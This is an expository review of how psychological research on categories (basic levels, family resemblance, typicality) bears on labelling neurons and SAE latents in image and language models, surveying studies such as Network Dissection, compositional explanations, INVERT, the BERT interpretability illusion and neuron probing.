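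Category utility also suggests that knowledge alone isn't enough to move the preferred level down. In our example, a dog expert would need to know more than 85 distinguishing features of each of the two breeds before "beagle" scored higher than "dog". This is because each extra breed feature also helps someone who hears only "dog", since they can guess it correctly some of the time. Narrowing the population, as we did when we kept only the dogs, moves the preferred level down much more easily. Something similar may happen to a birdwatcher who spends most days comparing birds with other birds.

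The preferred level can also vary within a single category. Tanaka and Taylor describe an experiment by Murphy and Brownell in which people were faster to confirm that a picture showed a penguin than that it showed a bird. People judge penguins to be poor examples of birds (low typicality) and can easily tell them apart from other birds. Rosch and colleagues suspected that bean bag chairs work the same way.

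The preferred level also differs between cultures. Rosch and colleagues had expected "maple", "trout" and "eagle" to be basic, because the anthropologist Brent Berlin had evidence that the first plant names in a language refer to genera, such as oak or maple. But their students treated "tree", "fish" and "bird" as basic. Rosch and colleagues thought that both levels were probably available, and that city dwellers didn't know the attributes that distinguish an oak from a maple. They claimed that the principle behind basic categories is universal, but not the categories themselves.

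The best level can depend on the time available, even for the same person and picture. Rogers and Patterson (2007), in *Object categorization*, report that the usual advantage of basic names like "bird" over general ones like "animal" reverses when people have to answer very quickly. It also reverses in patients whose conceptual knowledge is impaired. A poster by Rogers, Watling and colleagues, *A basic-level disadvantage for speeded category-verification*, describes both effects. Among nine patients with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of what things are, the most severely affected could still match pictures to "animal" but did reliably worse with names like "bird". Healthy volunteers had to answer in time with a beep. The advantage of "bird" over "animal" disappeared when the deadline was 250 milliseconds earlier than their normal response time for basic names,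 and "animal" was ahead when it was 400 milliseconds earlier.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people recognise a bird first and then infer that it is an animal. Rogers and colleagues explain it with a neural network model in which similar things have similar patterns of activity. Animals together occupy a broad region of possible patterns, and birds occupy a small cluster inside it. As the model processes a picture of a bird, its activity enters the broad region first, so "animal" starts to activate early. But "bird" activates faster once the activity nears the bird cluster, and it reaches the response threshold first. Damage that blurs the patterns does more harm to names that depend on a small cluster. Close and Pothos (2012), in *Object Categorization*, offer a different explanation based on simplicity, but they also treat the reversal as a real effect.

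Using brain recordings, Iordan, Greene and colleagues (2015) found that early visual areas represent objects best at the narrow level, mostly because objects of the same narrow kind share simple visual features. This advantage over the basic level shrinks in later areas, so the best level may differ between parts of the same visual system.

### The basic level has no fixed depth

Basic categories sit at different depths in a taxonomy, so an interpreter can't get a list of them by cutting the tree at a single level. Rosch and colleagues observed that English speakers tend to name mammals one level lower than other animals. We say "dog" and "cat" rather than "mammal", but we use "bird" and "fish".

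For *Basic Level Categorization Facilitates Visual Object Recognition*, Wang and Cottrell (2015) needed basic-level labels for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with categories taken from WordNet. They started with 1,860 categories, of which 1,000 were leaves of the tree. They asked online workers whether each one was basic, broader or narrower, and settled some disagreements by hand. This left 308 basic categories at very different heights. "Wolf" was at height 2, "dog" at 5 and "fish" at 9, so labeling everything at the height of "dog" would replace "wolf" with a broader category and "fish" with narrower ones. Some categories also overlapped. A minivan counted as both a car and a van, and Wang and Cottrell assigned it to whichever they reached first going up the tree.

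The names people prefer occur at many depths in WordNet, so depth doesn't measure how natural a concept is. It doesn't measure generality evenly either, because the number of steps between two concepts depends on how many intermediate categories the compilers included. "Dog" covers 118 of the 1,000 leaf categories in ImageNet, far more than most basic categories do. If a researcher scores units by the depth of the lowest common ancestor of their inputs, two units with the same score can differ in how closely related their inputs are when they belong to different branches. Such scores are safer for comparing units within a branch than for comparing a dog unit with a fish unit.

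### What this means for labelling units

The basic level is a sensible default for labels that people will read, since people understand and use basic-level names most easily. The same preference can make labels too broad, because someone who finds only huskies among a unit's most activating pictures may well write "dog". Vision-language models also tend to produce basic-level names.

It is less clear that a network would favour the same level as its users. A network trained to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes has to tell 118 kinds of dog apart, which makes it more like a dog expert than like one of Rosch's students. Sorting photographs also doesn't involve sitting on chairs or avoiding swallowing coins, so some of the features that make these categories useful to people are missing from the network's task.

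Wang and Cottrell's results are only weak evidence that basic categories suit networks especially well. They trained a network on the 308 basic categories before training it on all 1,000 classes. The correct class was then among its top five guesses 82.1 percent of the time, compared with 80.1 percent for the standard network. But starting with 305 other categories, chosen at random from the same category tree, gave 81.2 percent, as did training the standard network for longer.

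An interpreter who calls "dog" one concept because it is basic is relying on which features a particular group of people notice and which things they usually need to tell apart. That suits most readers, but a dog breeder, who needs to distinguish breeds, could reasonably object.

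## Do a unit's strongest activations show its whole meaning?

Interpreters usually read only the ten or twenty inputs that activate a unit most strongly, then write a label that fits those. Whether the label also fits the other inputs that activate the unit depends partly on how the members of a category relate to one another, and psychologists have found that they can have surprisingly little in common.

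### Categories without a common property

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that the things we call by one name may be connected by overlapping similarities, which he called a family resemblance, without all sharing any one feature. For example, if four things have the features AB, BC, CD and DE, each shares a feature with a neighbour, but no feature belongs to all four.

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tested whether ordinary categories work this way. They took six broad categories, such as fruit, furniture and vehicles, and chose 20 members of each, ranging from good examples to poor ones. For each member, 20 students spent 90 seconds listing attributes. In four categories, only one attribute applied to all 20 members, and in the other two none did. Even the shared attributes, such as "you eat it" for fruit, weren't always distinctive.

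Rosch and Mervis then weighted each attribute by the number of members that had it, and scored each member by adding up the weights of its attributes. A car scores highly because most of its attributes also belong to other vehicles. These scores closely matched the typicality ratings that other students had given on a seven-point scale, with a rank correlation between 0.84 and 0.94 in every category. Rosch and Mervis call the clearest examples of a category its prototype, and their results suggest that these members share the most attributes with the rest of the category.

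Rosch and Mervis found that the five most typical vehicles (car, truck, bus, motorcycle and train) had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical (horse, blimp, skates, wheelbarrow and elevator) had two. When told about the results, most people insisted that the members of each category must have many attributes in common, even if they couldn't name any. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people think of the best examples, which do have a lot in common. An interpreter who reads only a unit's top examples could easily make the same mistake and assume that everything that activates the unit has as much in common as those examples do.

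Rosch and Mervis invented categories of letter strings to check that overlap can produce typicality. One contained JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB, HMQBL, MQBLF and QBLFS, with the letters of each string scrambled. No letter is in all six, but the middle two strings share the most letters with the others. While learning categories built this way, students made about half as many errors on the middle strings as on the outer ones, and they later ranked the middle strings as more typical.

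Variety among a unit's inputs doesn't by itself show that the unit has several meanings. A unit that fires on cars, sleds and elevators may simply respond to vehicles. But family resemblance can't justify treating every mixture as one concept, because a long enough chain of shared features would connect almost any two things. The categories that Rosch and Mervis studied also had a centre, whose members shared many features with one another and few with neighbouring categories. A vehicle unit should therefore fire on central members such as cars and trucks, and "vehicle" is the wrong label for a unit that fires on horses and elevators but not on cars.

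### Unclear edges and ad hoc categories

People also disagree about where a category ends. *Ad hoc categories* (Barsalou, 1983) gives the example of a radio, which people aren't sure is furniture. If a unit fires on chairs, tables and radios, its IoU with "furniture" will depend on whether the person who drew up the list of furniture included radios.

Barsalou mainly studied ad hoc categories, which people put together for a purpose. One example is "things to take from one's home during a fire", which includes children, the dog, the stereo and blankets. These have little in common apart from the purpose. Students still agreed about which members of such categories were typical as closely as they did for ordinary categories like birds and fruit. The average correlation between two students' ratings was 0.56 for the ad hoc categories and 0.50 for the ordinary ones.

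In two earlier studies, Barsalou found no relation between how typical a member of an ad hoc category is and how much it resembles the other members. These categories cut across the usual groupings, and their most typical members can be extreme ones. The best examples of "things not to eat on a diet", for instance, are the foods with the most calories, whatever else they are like.

Ad hoc categories are hard to recognise without knowing their purpose. Barsalou asked 24 students what category a set of four items belonged to. One set was moving to a remote part of Wyoming, sailing around the world, going to Mexico, and becoming a drunk in Detroit. Half the students first read a short story about a man whom the Mafia wanted to kill, which makes it fairly obvious that the items are ways to escape. Barsalou measured how far the students' answers agreed, with 1 meaning that they all named the same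 category. For the ad hoc sets, agreement was 0.90 with a story and 0.59 without. For ordinary categories, it was 0.98 without a story. Students without a story also proposed a category for 31 percent of the sets of unrelated items.

Interpreters often see a unit's inputs but not what the network uses the unit for. Templeton and colleagues found a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that fires on misspelled variable names, division by zero, and attempts to add text to a number. These inputs look different, but all are mistakes in a program. The latent didn't fire on the same misspelling in ordinary English. When the researchers forced it to a high value while the model processed correct code, the model wrote an error message for a nonexistent mistake. These results make "error in code" a much better label than a list of unrelated patterns, although Templeton and colleagues suspect that other latents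 represent other kinds of error.

### How high should activation be to count?

Suppose a unit's activation is 1.0 on dogs, 0.6 on wolves, 0.4 on foxes, 0.3 on teddy bears and zero on everything else, and we have 100 pictures of each of these four. To compare the unit with a concept, an interpreter has to choose a threshold above which the unit counts as active. The table shows three thresholds, with "canine" covering dogs, wolves and foxes.

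| Threshold | Active pictures | IoU with "dog" | IoU with "canine" | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Dogs | 1.0 | 0.33 | One meaning: dog |
| 0.35 | Dogs, wolves, foxes | 0.33 | 1.0 | One meaning: canine |
| 0.2 | Dogs, wolves, foxes, teddy bears | 0.25 | 0.75 | Canine, perhaps with a second meaning |

Every row uses the same unit and concept list. Lowering the threshold broadens the best label, much as moving up a taxonomy does, until the threshold includes something that the taxonomy places elsewhere.

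Looking at only the top 20 pictures has the same effect as setting a very high threshold. The interpreter would see nothing but dogs, although dogs account for only 43 percent of the unit's total activation (1.0 out of 2.3). The label also depends on the set of pictures the top 20 are drawn from. If that set came entirely from a wildlife park with no dogs, the top 20 would be wolves, and the interpreter would probably write "wolf".

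One hypothesis about the network is that its activations work like typicality ratings. Dogs would then be at the centre of the concept and teddy bears at its edge, and the top examples would include only the centre. This doesn't follow from the psychology. Rosch warned that the principles of categorization were not a model of how people's minds process categories, let alone how a neural network does.

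Activation might also rise because a picture is sharper, because it contains three dogs, or because the network assigns a higher probability to a dog being present. The formula for a neuron also makes activation keep increasing as the input moves further in the direction of the neuron's weights, with no peak at an average dog. The strongest input could therefore be an exaggerated dog, just as the best example of a food to avoid on a diet is the one with the most calories.

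### Ratings at different strengths

Templeton and colleagues tested how well the descriptions of four latents fitted the text as activation weakened. They chose latents that seemed to have straightforward meanings and collected about 1,000 activations of each. They asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate the fit from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for text that the latent "cleanly identifies". The strongest activations all fitted the descriptions well, and the ratings fell as activation weakened.

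The strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge latent were nearly all on references to the bridge. It fired more weakly on references to similar bridges, other monuments and other San Francisco landmarks. The latent for transit infrastructure fired strongly on trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes, and weakly on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular mechanical parts.

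Templeton and colleagues suggest that a latent may fire strongly on central examples and weakly on related ideas, which is close to the typicality hypothesis. They also list several rivals:

- The strength may represent the model's confidence that the concept is present.
- The SAE may have separated the concepts imperfectly.
- Other concepts whose directions aren't quite at right angles may interfere.
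- The description may be slightly wrong, in a way that shows mainly at low activations.

We can't distinguish between these explanations using the ratings, but we should expect the last one to play some part whenever people write a description from the strongest examples. The examples also don't fit typicality very well. Another San Francisco landmark is something people associate with the Golden Gate Bridge, not a poor example of it.

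Templeton and colleagues worry less about weak activations because the strongest ones affect the model's behaviour most. They also note that setting activations below a threshold to zero can make latents more specific without adding much reconstruction error. This is reasonable if the aim is a cleaner dictionary, but the choice of threshold then helps determine how broad each unit is.

The ratings measure specificity (whether the concept is present when the latent fires) but not sensitivity (whether the latent fires when the concept is present). A latent that fires only on huskies could therefore get a high rating for the description "dogs". Templeton and colleagues couldn't measure sensitivity rigorously, because it is hard to generate an unbiased sample of texts about a concept. As a basic check, they gave the model the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages,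 and the bridge latent fired strongly on all of them.

### The BERT interpretability illusion

A unit's top examples can have an obvious theme and still be misleading. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early language model, using about 625,000 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. For each neuron they examined in the final layer, they read the ten sentences in each collection that activated it most.

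On Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they began with a date and described a historical event. In the novels, they described characters taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. An interpreter who had only one of these collections could have labeled the neuron confidently without seeing the other patterns.

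Annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether each set was a neuron's top ten or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the top-ten sets but in only 14 percent of the random sets. Across the four collections, the neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

Bolukbasi and colleagues ran the same test on random directions in BERT's activation space, and both annotators found patterns in 82 percent of the top tens. BERT's training doesn't single out random directions, so a pattern in a neuron's top ten is weak evidence that the neuron represents anything in particular, even though the results look like polysemanticity.

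Bolukbasi and colleagues trace much of the illusion to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations and form clusters, so the cluster furthest in a given direction tends to fill the top ten. Each collection occupies a different region of the space, so the top ten come from a different cluster in each. Annotators also contributed to the illusion, because some saw patterns much more readily than others.

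The neuron's activation range would have been a warning. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten sentences from two collections, the activation ranges overlapped only 38 percent of the time. In the other cases, even the weakest sentence in one top ten activated the neuron more than the strongest in the other. The sentences in the lower list ranked highest only because their collection had none that activated the neuron more.

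The study also gives a reason to doubt that the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly are typical examples of its concept. The 1 percent of Quora questions that were furthest on average from the others filled 48 percent of the places in the neurons' top tens. A single question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. It is probably an unusual sentence that is extreme in many directions, rather than one of the best examples of 56 different concepts. Outliers don't explain the whole illusion, though, since it persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 10 percent of questions.

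Some neurons did have a consistent relationship with particular words. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within a single collection, this happened for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7 percent by chance. It happened in all four collections for 1.9 percent of pairs, still far more than chance would produce. Because this method uses the whole range of activation, it can detect a gradual trend that the ten strongest activations would not show.

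The researchers used one set of activations for each whole sentence, so the illusion may be weaker for SAE latents, which people usually study token by token. Trying several collections of text and comparing the results with random directions are still useful checks for latents.

### Do language models have human typicality?

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 language models with classic data on human categories, including Rosch's typicality ratings. The data covered 1,049 items in 34 categories. They sorted each model's internal vectors for the items into as many clusters as there were human categories, then measured how well the clusters matched the categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The average was about 0.55 at each model's best layer, so the models group things partly as people do.

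The match with typicality was much weaker. Shani and colleagues measured how similar each item's vector was to the vector for its category name, for example "robin" and "bird", and compared this with people's typicality ratings. The rank correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models of the kind chatbots use. The layers that best separated categories were generally worse at matching typicality within them.

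This is indirect evidence about units, because two words can have dissimilar vectors overall while a particular "bird" latent still fires more on robins than on penguins. A direct test would present many kinds of bird in otherwise identical sentences and compare the latent's activations with human ratings of how typical each bird is. Until someone runs that test on a given unit, we shouldn't assume that the inputs that activate it most strongly are the ones people would call most typical.

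### Facets, senses and unrelated meanings

Inputs that look different may be facets of one concept, such as the inside and outside of a shop, or related senses of a word, such as "chicken" the bird and "chicken" the meat. They may also be unrelated, like a bat that flies and a bat that hits a ball. Confusingly, linguists call related senses of a word polysemy, while interpretability researchers use "polysemantic" only for the unrelated case.

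Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, give a clear example of facets. They studied an image classifier whose final layer has one neuron per class, so we know what each neuron is meant to detect. For a given class, they sorted about 1,300 training pictures into ten groups, using the network's internal activations, and then used each group to generate an image that strongly activated the class neuron. The images for the "grocery store" neuron included rows of produce, a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. An interpreter who didn't know the class might have called this neuron polysemantic.

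Nobody has decided what neurons earlier in the network should detect. One neuron's 15 most activating pictures included turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that it might represent "something underwater", or might be a true mixture. Two other visualization methods didn't settle the question, and counting groups wouldn't either, because the researchers choose how many groups to make. They list finding the true number of facets as an open problem.

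Pictures chosen to separate the two readings would be more informative. If the neuron detects underwater scenes, it should fire on coral and submarines but not on a turtle walking up a beach. If it detects a mixture of divers and sea animals, it should fire on the turtle but not on the coral or submarines.

Translation can help show whether a unit responds to a word or to its meaning. French has separate words for the two kinds of bat, so a unit that fires on both in English but on neither in French is probably responding to the English word. The Golden Gate Bridge latent doesn't depend on wording in this way, since it fires on several languages and on pictures. Translation is less decisive for "chicken", because a unit that fires on both the bird and the meat in every language might have one broad meaning or two related ones, depending on whether our vocabulary of concepts has one entry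 for chicken or two.

A similar test could show why teddy bears activate the unit. If they are borderline cases of a dog concept, a toy dog should activate the unit more than a teddy bear does, and a toy octopus should hardly activate it. If the unit has a second meaning, "soft toy", the octopus should activate it about as much as the bear does.

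## What happens to a neuron's label when the concept list changes?

Several research groups have labelled neurons from concept lists they could extend, combine or rearrange, so we can compare the labels one neuron gets from different vocabularies. Most of these studies date from 2017 to 2023 and cover image classifiers. Open-ended descriptions have since largely replaced fixed lists, but fixed lists make it easier to change the vocabulary while keeping the neuron the same.

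### One label from a fixed list

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) labelled neurons automatically by comparing their activations with pictures in which people had marked the concepts. They merged several collections of these pictures into one called Broden, which has over a thousand concepts: scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels apply to outlined regions, and one pixel can have several, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

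They studied convolutional networks, which apply each neuron at many positions in a picture and so produce a map of activations. For each neuron, the procedure is:

1. Record the neuron's activation at every position in every picture.
2. Find the threshold that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5 percent of those positions.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its picture and mark the area above the threshold.
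4. For each concept, compute the IoU of the marked area and the area that people labelled, with totals taken over the whole collection.
5. Keep the concept with the highest IoU, and call the neuron a detector of it if the IoU is above 0.04.

The last threshold is lenient. If the neuron and the concept cover equal areas, only about 8 percent of each area needs to overlap. Bau and colleagues mainly wanted to compare networks, and they report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. The score is far from enough to show that a "lamp detector" responds only to lamps.

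The procedure also favours concepts of a certain size. Every neuron is active on 0.5 percent of positions, so if a concept fills 10 percent of the image area, its IoU can't be much above 0.05, even if the neuron never fires outside it. Some broad labels weren't available because Bau and colleagues removed 29 synonyms they considered too general, such as "machine" for "car". They also kept only the best label for each neuron, so a neuron with two meanings would appear to have one.

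A neuron can score poorly because the concept list lacks a suitable concept, even when people can interpret the neuron. Bau and colleagues studied neurons that people could interpret in AlexNet, an early image classifier. They asked raters whether each label described the image patches that activated the neuron most. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 91 percent of labels written by people and 71 percent of automatic labels. In the first layer, they accepted 82 percent of the human labels but only 37 percent of the automatic ones, because the concept list, Broden, had too few colours and textures to describe most of those neurons. One neuron in a later layer got the automatic label "crosswalk", while a person had labelled it "horizontal lines".

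Still, the labels reflect something about the neurons. When Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 neurons of the last convolutional layer with random mixtures of them that preserved all the information, the mixtures matched 80 percent fewer distinct concepts. But in the BERT study, annotators who could describe any pattern found one in random directions about as often as in neurons. The networks and tests were different, but scoring a fixed list of concepts over a whole collection makes it harder to find a pattern in everything.

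### Combining labels with AND, OR and NOT

Mu and Andreas used the same threshold and the same kind of labelled pictures, but let each label be a formula. They studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 network trained to recognise scenes, and started from 1,105 concepts. There are too many formulas to try them all, so they used beam search, which takes the ten best single concepts, extends each with another concept, keeps the ten best results and repeats. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that beam search may miss the best formula, for example when two concepts fit well together but neither makes the top ten alone.

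The mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some increase was almost inevitable, since a single concept was still allowed and a longer formula can be tailored to the pictures. For similar reasons, Oikarinen and colleagues advise testing an explanation on data that weren't used to find it. The average fit also remained low. Mu and Andreas suggest that noisy activations, neuron errors and concepts missing from the list might explain the remaining mismatch.

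The best single label for unit 106 was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. With a formula of ten concepts, the IoU rose to 0.17. The formula included bullrings, pitches, and courts or fields for volleyball, baseball, tennis and badminton, but excluded football fields and railings. An interpreter would think the unit was a narrow detector if they had only the single label, or that it had many meanings if they counted the places in the formula. Mu and Andreas describe it as a detector of sports fields in general, except football fields.

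The 128 neurons they inspected, described earlier, show how often such a reading was possible. The table lists all their verdicts, with a shortened formula of each kind.

| Verdict | Neurons | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One visual theme, related words | 50 | vineyard OR orchard OR corn field |
| One visual theme, unrelated words | 28 | cradle OR autobus OR fire escape |
| Narrower version of a listed concept | 10 | (water OR river) AND NOT blue |
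| At least some unrelated concepts | 40 | bookcase OR fire station OR book |

That makes 31 percent of the neurons polysemantic. If we had judged by the words alone and called a neuron polysemantic whenever its formula joined unrelated ones, we would probably have added all 28 neurons in the second row, such as the one for vertical rails, for a total of 68 of 128, or 53 percent. A cruder rule that counted every separate name as a meaning would also have included most of the 50 neurons in the first row.

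The lower figure isn't definitive either, because it depends on what two researchers could see in the pictures. They classed one neuron as polysemantic because it responded to columns and chandeliers, but its formula included courthouses, throne rooms, ballrooms and embassies, so someone else might have called it a detector of grand buildings.

A higher-scoring label doesn't always describe a neuron better. Unit 32 got the label "red", with an IoU of 0.045. With three concepts, the IoU rose to 0.058, but the label became a list of places starting with fire stations and bullrings. Mu and Andreas described the neuron as responding to "red things", which is much closer to the original label.

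Longer formulas also make neurons look more specialised. With single concepts, only 42 percent of the labels that occurred belonged to just one neuron, and 15 neurons were labelled "pool table". With three concepts the figure was 97 percent, and with ten it was 100 percent. Mu and Andreas take this as evidence of specialisation, but there are more than 200 million ways to choose three concepts from the list, so slight differences between neurons can produce different formulas. "Sink OR toilet OR bathtub" and "sink OR toilet OR countertop" count as two labels, though most people would call both neurons bathroom detectors.

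A stronger reason to accept a refined label is that it lets us predict something the plain one doesn't. The neuron for water that isn't blue contributes to the network's prediction of "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas turned the water blue in a picture classified as "swimming hole", the prediction changed to "grotto", and the same happened in several other networks. The label "water" would have given no reason to expect this.

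The list also affects what we can infer about the network from a good fit. Mu and Andreas found that the scene classifier was more accurate on inputs that activated its well-explained neurons (a correlation of 0.31). For a network that predicts whether one sentence follows from another, they labeled neurons using a list of common words, parts of speech and measures of word overlap, and the correlation was −0.60. A neuron that such simple concepts describe well probably implements a crude shortcut, such as treating the word "nobody" as a sign of contradiction.

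### Setting a minimum breadth

In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) introduced INVERT, which lets the user control how broad a neuron's label is by setting the minimum share of photographs it must cover. INVERT searches for formulas much as Mu and Andreas did, and it needs only whole pictures to be labeled. They used 50,000 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 1,000 classes, and added 473 broader categories from WordNet, such as "truck" and "motor vehicle".

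It also uses a different measure of fit, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). Take every pair made up of one picture $x$ without the concept and one picture $y$ with it. If $f$ is the neuron's activation, and there are $n_0$ pictures without the concept and $n_1$ with it, then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } f(x) < f(y)}{n_0\, n_1}$$

This is the probability that a random picture of the concept activates the neuron more than a random picture of anything else. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Calculating it doesn't require an activation threshold.

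Neuron 88 of a ResNet18 got three labels as Bykov and colleagues raised the minimum:

| Label | Share of photographs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck | 0.3% | 0.96 |
| (Recreational vehicle OR truck) AND NOT pickup | 0.7% | 0.92 |
| (Public transport OR motor vehicle) AND NOT car | 1.6% | 0.82 |

The neuron, the photographs and the basic concepts were the same each time. All three labels would suit a neuron that responds to large, boxy vehicles, a category that has no single name in the list. The falling AUC doesn't show that the narrowest label is the most accurate description, because AUC tends to favour rare concepts.

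Suppose a neuron responds equally to huskies and beagles, and less to everything else. In our collection of eight kinds of photograph, the label "husky" has an AUC of 0.93, because one in seven of the other photographs shows a beagle, and half the time a beagle activates the neuron more than a husky does. In a collection of 1,000 equally common classes, only one in 999 of the other photographs shows a beagle, and the AUC of "husky" rises to 0.9995. The label "husky or beagle" has an AUC of 1 in both collections, so leaving out beagles lowers the AUC by 0.07 in the first collection but by only 0.0005 in the second.

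Adding beagles to the label can lower its score much more. Suppose huskies activate the neuron more than anything else does, but 4 percent of unrelated photographs activate it more than a beagle does. "Husky" then has an AUC of 1, while "husky or beagle" has an AUC of about 0.98, the average of 1 for huskies and 0.96 for beagles. In a large collection, the AUC of a broad label is roughly the average of the AUCs of its parts, and the best part always scores at least as high as that average.

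Bykov and colleagues found this pattern in 50 neurons from each of four classifiers. With no minimum concept size, the best label was typically a single class. A single-class label is fine if the neuron detects only one class. In the output layers of three ImageNet classifiers, where each neuron has a known class, INVERT identified that class for 73 to 87 percent of neurons. For neurons inside the network, nobody knows the right breadth in advance, so the user's minimum largely determines how broad the label is. AUC also failed Oikarinen and colleagues' tests of whether a metric responds to missing or extra concept labels.

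The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of concept list. Bykov and colleagues labelled neurons in a scene classifier with formulas of up to three concepts. Formulas chosen for their AUC averaged an AUC of 0.998 and an IoU of only 0.003. Those chosen for their IoU averaged an AUC of 0.82 and an IoU of 0.085.

Adding a concept can replace a neuron's label. INVERT first gave neuron 154 of the ResNet18 the label "African chameleon". Bykov and colleagues knew that ImageNet classifiers sometimes rely on Chinese watermarks, so they added 50 pictures with overlaid Chinese text and 50 with overlaid Latin text. The label then became "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. The neuron was also one of the three with the most influence on the class "carton", which would be hard to explain if it detected chameleons.

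### Neurons for nested concepts

*HINT* (Wang, Lee and Qi, 2022) starts from concepts instead of neurons. It takes concepts from a WordNet hierarchy above the ImageNet classes and trains a simple classifier to recognise each one from a layer's activations. It then estimates each neuron's contribution using Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a neuron to random groups of other neurons. A neuron can contribute to any number of concepts, so the method doesn't have to give it a single label.

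In VGG19, a network trained only on the narrow ImageNet classes, neuron 445 was the largest contributor to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", and it also contributed to "canine". Counting each concept separately would give the neuron five meanings, but the concepts are nested in the taxonomy, so they could equally be one meaning at an uncertain level. These five contributions alone don't determine the level, because a neuron that responds to all animals also helps to distinguish dogs from cars. Neuron 445 also contributed to "bird", which suggests that its meaning is at least as broad as "vertebrate".

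Neuron 199 contributed to both "bird" and "car", which have no close common ancestor. When Wang and colleagues applied their bird classifier to pictures of cars, it responded to the wheels. The neuron looks more like a mixture of concepts, unless birds and wheels share some shape that isn't in WordNet. However, the scores measure the size of a neuron's effect on the classifier and ignore its direction, so a neuron could get a high score for "bird" by firing on things that aren't birds.

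Wang and colleagues say that this method can't handle concepts outside the hierarchy and doesn't work well for concepts below the lowest level, so it can't show that a neuron responds only to huskies in snow.

### From fixed lists to open descriptions

Researchers now rarely limit themselves to concepts already marked in a data set. For language models, they commonly have another language model describe each neuron in free text. For image models, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) trace a similar move in *CoSy*, from fixed labels to formulas and then to open vocabularies.

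La Rosa and Gilpin kept the formulas but replaced the human-drawn outlines with outlines from a model that can segment any concept the user names. With the human annotators' concept list, the model's outlines gave an average IoU similar to that of the human outlines. It was 0.212 compared with 0.219 for the neurons' weakest range of activations, and 0.079 compared with 0.070 for the strongest. An interpreter can therefore try a finer or coarser list without paying people to annotate the images again.

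In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) label neurons without using outlines. They take the image patches that activate a neuron most, average the vectors that a model like CLIP produces for them, and give the neuron the closest label from a list the user writes. If no label is closer than an empty text, the neuron stays unlabelled. The method identified over a hundred neurons in a ResNet50 as related to "dog". A list of breeds or fur textures would probably give many of them different labels.

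Some neurons that the network used to recognise an ox matched no concept on the list. Dreyer and colleagues inspected them by hand and found that they responded to palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, which tend to appear in the training pictures of oxen. Someone who checked only the labelled neurons would have missed these bad reasons for predicting "ox".

Dreyer and colleagues also compared two versions of this network. One had a neuron for both mops and the Komondor, a dog whose white coat looks like a mop. The other, which was trained more extensively, had a neuron for the Komondor alone. The first neuron has a single meaning only if the concept list includes something like "mop-like texture".

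Free descriptions can also be too vague to test. MILAN, a system that writes its own descriptions of neurons, produced phrases such as "white areas" and "similar patterns". Kopf and colleagues generated pictures from each description and checked whether these activated the neuron more than ordinary pictures did. In each of the six networks they tested, MILAN's average AUC was 0.65 or lower, while two methods that choose labels from a list mostly scored above 0.8. Kopf and colleagues think this is partly because image generators struggle to draw abstract phrases, so a correct label may score poorly just because it is abstract.

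### Is the label too broad or too narrow?

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used two numbers to compare a label's breadth with a neuron's. They trained probes on seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Probes are small classifiers that predict a property of the text from a model's activations. Restricting a probe to one neuron identifies the neuron that best predicts the property.

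Precision is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are right. For a single neuron, this is roughly how often the property is present when the neuron fires. Recall is the share of cases with the property that the probe catches, or roughly how often the neuron fires when the property is present. (Oikarinen and colleagues use the two words the other way round, because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity.)

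| Situation | Precision | Recall | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label too broad | High | Low | "French" for a neuron that fires only on French nouns |
| Label too narrow | Low | High | "Beagle" for a neuron that fires on all dogs |
| Label names one part of a mixture | Low | High | "Taxi" for a neuron that fires on huskies and taxis |

When Gurnee and colleagues probed the largest model for verbs, they found a neuron with high precision and low recall. It fired on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive verbs or certain participles. When they probed for passive verbs, they found a neuron with low precision and high recall. It fired on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some participles that describe nouns.

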